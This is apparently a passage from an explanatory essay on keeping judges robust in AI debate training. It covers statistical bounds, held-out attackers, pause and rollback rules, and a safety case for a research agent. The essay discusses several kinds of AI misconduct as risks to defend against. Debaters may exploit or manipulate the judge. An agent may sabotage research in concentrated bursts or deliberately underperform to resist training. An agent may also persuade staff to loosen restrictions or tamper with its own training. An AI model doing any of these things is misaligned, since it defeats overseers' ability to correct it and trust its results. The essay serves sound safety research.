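Suppose a held-out attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts to fool the finished judge, and all of them fail. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, we can set the chance of 3,000 failures in a row to 5%:

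$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$$

The solution is p ≈ 0.001, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds less than about 0.1% of the time. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) explains the usual shortcut: after n attempts without a success, the rate is probably below 3/n.

A rate of 0.1% may still be unsafe, because debaters get many more attempts during training. Lyu and colleagues' runs had 300 steps with 256 responses each, or 76,800 responses. At a constant rate of 0.1%, about 77 of these would be rewarded exploits. The rate may also grow, because each reward makes the exploit more common. If it grew by a relative 1% per step, there would be about 480 rewarded exploits. At 2% per step, there would be about 4,850, and the exploit would make up more than a third of all responses by the end. Some exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments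 took off after as few as 234 rewards, so 77 might do little harm, but 480 could be enough to start a takeover.

The limit of 0.1% applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. Another attacker, trained in the same way from a different random seed, might find an exploit that works every time. The same formula shows how little a few failed attackers can rule out:

| Independently trained attackers, all of which failed | Share of such attackers that could still succeed (95% confidence) |
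|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Few developers have the budget for 59 attackers. In the Go experiments, a strong attacker appeared only in the ninth round, after several weak ones, so part of the testing budget may be better spent on more attackers than on thousands of attempts from one.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts are ten tries at each of 300 questions, and success depends almost entirely on the question, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent attempts, and the limit is about 1%. False accepts and false rejects need separate limits because each can occur in only some of the debates. If the proposer is right in 2,700 of the 3,000 debates, only the other 300 could have produced a false accept. Even if none did, the limit on the false-accept rate for wrong answers is about 1%.

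The value of a zero count also depends on how thoroughly the labellers looked for exploits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for those effects. If the labellers recognise only half of the exploits, 3,000 trials with none recorded put an upper limit of 0.2% on the exploit rate instead of 0.1%. If they never recognise a certain exploit, the trials provide no evidence of how common it is.

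Developers can sometimes estimate rates that are too low to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that measures how likely each query is to trigger an unwanted behaviour and tracks how the highest probabilities grow with sample size. From 1,000 queries, the method can forecast the riskiest cases among 100,000. A developer could do the same with a judge's chance of a false accept on each question. But the forecasts can depend heavily on which queries are in the test set, and training would change the debaters after the forecast.

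### Testing before and during the run

A test plan should start with held-out attackers, which the developer trains against the frozen judge on questions with known answers. The developer should train several proposers and several critics, each at least as much as the planned run will train the debaters. A few should also get more compute or start from a stronger model. For each attacker, the developer records how much compute it needed to succeed or, if it failed, the total it used.

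The developer needs a labelled sample that covers every stage of the run. Suppose a tenth of the questions have known answers, and the debaters can't tell which ones. With 256 debates per step, 40 steps produce about 1,024 labelled debates. If three-quarters of the answers are right, the sample has about 768 right answers and 256 wrong ones.

Suppose the judge normally accepts 10% of wrong answers, which would be about 26 of the 256. By chance alone, it would accept more than 40 only about once in 500 checks. If an exploit doubled the false-accept rate to 20%, the judge would accept about 51, and the count would exceed 40 in about 95% of checks. A limit of 40 would therefore detect a serious exploit without causing many false alarms. A stricter limit would cause more of them, which matters because the developer will check many times. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 30 checks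 have a 45% chance of at least one, compared with 6% at the 0.2% chance per check that a limit of 40 gives.

The developer needs a separate limit for false rejects, because overall accuracy can stay the same while the error rates change. In this example, doubling the false-accept rate lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. If the false-reject rate also fell by 3.3 points, accuracy wouldn't change, so a proposer could be learning to exploit the judge without any drop in accuracy.

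A developer should also compare each check with the start of the run. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at first. Their weakened judge with a rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the standard judge without one, but the two declined at similar rates and led to nearly the same proposer accuracy.

Some warning signs don't require labels, but they are hard to interpret alone. The judge's written assessments became much shorter while the lone proposer was hacking the judge. With the weakened judge, however, the assessments became shorter in every version of the game, including the one with a rebuttal, where the proposer did well. A sudden drop in length is a good reason to label more debates, but it isn't enough to show that hacking has begun.

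### When to pause, roll back or stop

The developer should decide how to respond to these signs before the run begins, because explaining them away is tempting once the run has cost a lot of money and its reward curve looks good. The following rules are one reasonable set, though nobody has tested them in debate training.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One check exceeds a limit | Label a larger sample from the same steps |
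| The larger sample or the next check also exceeds it | Pause the debaters' training and read the wrong verdicts |
| The debaters are using an exploit more and more often | Roll back the debaters, repair the judge and test it with new attackers |
| The exploit or a close variant keeps returning after repairs | Stop training against this judge |
| The developer no longer has labels they trust | Stop, and keep the last debaters that passed a reliable check |

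Rolling back means restoring an earlier copy of the debaters, which should date from before the exploit began to spread. If the exploit had been spreading for 60 steps when the developer noticed it, a copy from 20 steps earlier would already have learned it. The developer can find a better starting point by searching saved debates for the exploit's first appearances. Repairing only the judge may not be enough, since the policies that Wolf and colleagues carried over between rounds did not recover once they had learned to exploit the reward model.

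The repaired judge also needs its own tests, because the 3,000 clean trials were evidence about the old judge, and retraining may have created new weaknesses while removing the one that caused the alarm. If new attackers succeed against the repaired judge with no more compute than attackers needed before, the repair has done little beyond fixing the known exploit, and another round of the same kind may not be worthwhile.

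### A safety case for a system trained by debate

Before deploying a system, a developer has to argue that it will be safe where it is going to be used, not only that its training went well. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for this. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main risk they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then returns something like a research paper. The company resets the data centre before the next project.

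The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training after deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the system can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

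Whether a system that sometimes errs is safe enough depends on a condition that Christiano (2021) defined in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour over long periods counts. The developer can then let it make mistakes and retrain it before they add up to anything serious. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than a constant times

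$$d \times k \times \sqrt{T}$$

Here d is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The standard proof doesn't apply to neural networks because their loss functions are too irregular, but Christiano argues that they should behave similarly.

Debate doesn't provide a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, d × ε′ × T. Suppose d is $10, k is 20, ε′ is 1% and the constant is 1. Over the first 10,000 decisions, the first term averages $2 per decision and the second $0.10. Over a million decisions, the first term's average falls to $0.20, but the second's stays at $0.10. Continued training gradually removes mistakes that the objective penalises but not those it rewards, so a persistent exploit belongs to the second term.

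The bound is useless if one decision could cause a disaster. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most guarantees of this type assume the learner can recover from every mistake. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict what the agent can do and ask how many bad actions it would need to take to sabotage effectively, assuming that every error does as much harm as it could.

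If the agent takes 500 actions in a project and 1% are bad on average, we expect five bad actions. Suppose the errors are independent. If sabotage requires 20 bad actions, the agent will almost never take enough, but if it requires only three, the agent will take enough in about 88% of projects. Errors that come from an exploit needn't be independent, though. An agent that knows a trick the judge always accepts could use it 20 times in one project and behave well in the next three, which would keep its average at 1%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread sabotage over several projects, but it doesn't prevent the agent from concentrating its bad actions in one.

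### Why debaters must not hold back

The equilibrium claim also requires evidence that the debaters haven't passed up high rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model could pass up such rewards through exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned models to underperform in this way and found that they could resist reinforcement learning in some tasks. This shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that debaters do it without such fine-tuning.

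Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, which they call a major gap. One of their ideas is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that the proposer wasn't exploration hacking. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the work objected that a complete solution to exploration hacking might be almost as hard as aligning the AI. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so the developer wouldn't know when they had become good enough.

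The safety case requires debaters that have found almost every strategy that earns reward, including any that fool the judge. This exploration guarantee conflicts with the view that a judge only has to survive one run, which tolerates blind spots because the debaters probably won't find them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is flawed. Training also continues after deployment with no fixed end, so the judge has to withstand debaters whose total training keeps growing.

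### Where updating the judge would fit

In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates people's verdicts on the small claims at the end of a debate. For the system to be right at equilibrium, people's verdicts must have limited systematic error, and the model must stay close to those verdicts. Updating the judge could help keep it close, because the developer can retrain it on cases where attackers make its verdicts differ from people's. Retraining can't correct mistakes in people's verdicts, because the model is trained on those verdicts as labels.

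To argue that the model imitates people accurately, Buhl and colleagues would rely mainly on showing that it can't deliberately deceive. A judge could still have ordinary blind spots, which require no intent to deceive. Testing against held-out attackers would provide more direct evidence, at least on questions with known answers. Even then, it would be unclear how small the remaining error must be and whether results from mathematics apply to research.

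The developer could also keep updating the judge after deployment, but retraining would then be slower to take effect. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and the developer can retrain it in one day. If it takes another 30 days to notice a new exploit, label examples and repair the judge, k rises from 1,000 to about 31,000 for that exploit, and the first term of the bound becomes 31 times as large. Each update also changes the reward, so the developer has to show again that the debaters are close to equilibrium.

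Even if the judge imitated people perfectly, other parts of the case would remain open. Debaters might still win with arguments whose flaw neither side can find. The company also has to keep its restrictions in place. In the forum discussion, a member of the team behind the sketch called the low-stakes claim the sketch's weakest part, because the agent might persuade staff to relax the rules or interfere with its own continued training.

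Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on honesty and expected them to compete to manipulate the judge. The team member was also unsure, but thought breaking arguments into small claims would favour honesty, since a debater could lose over a single inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.
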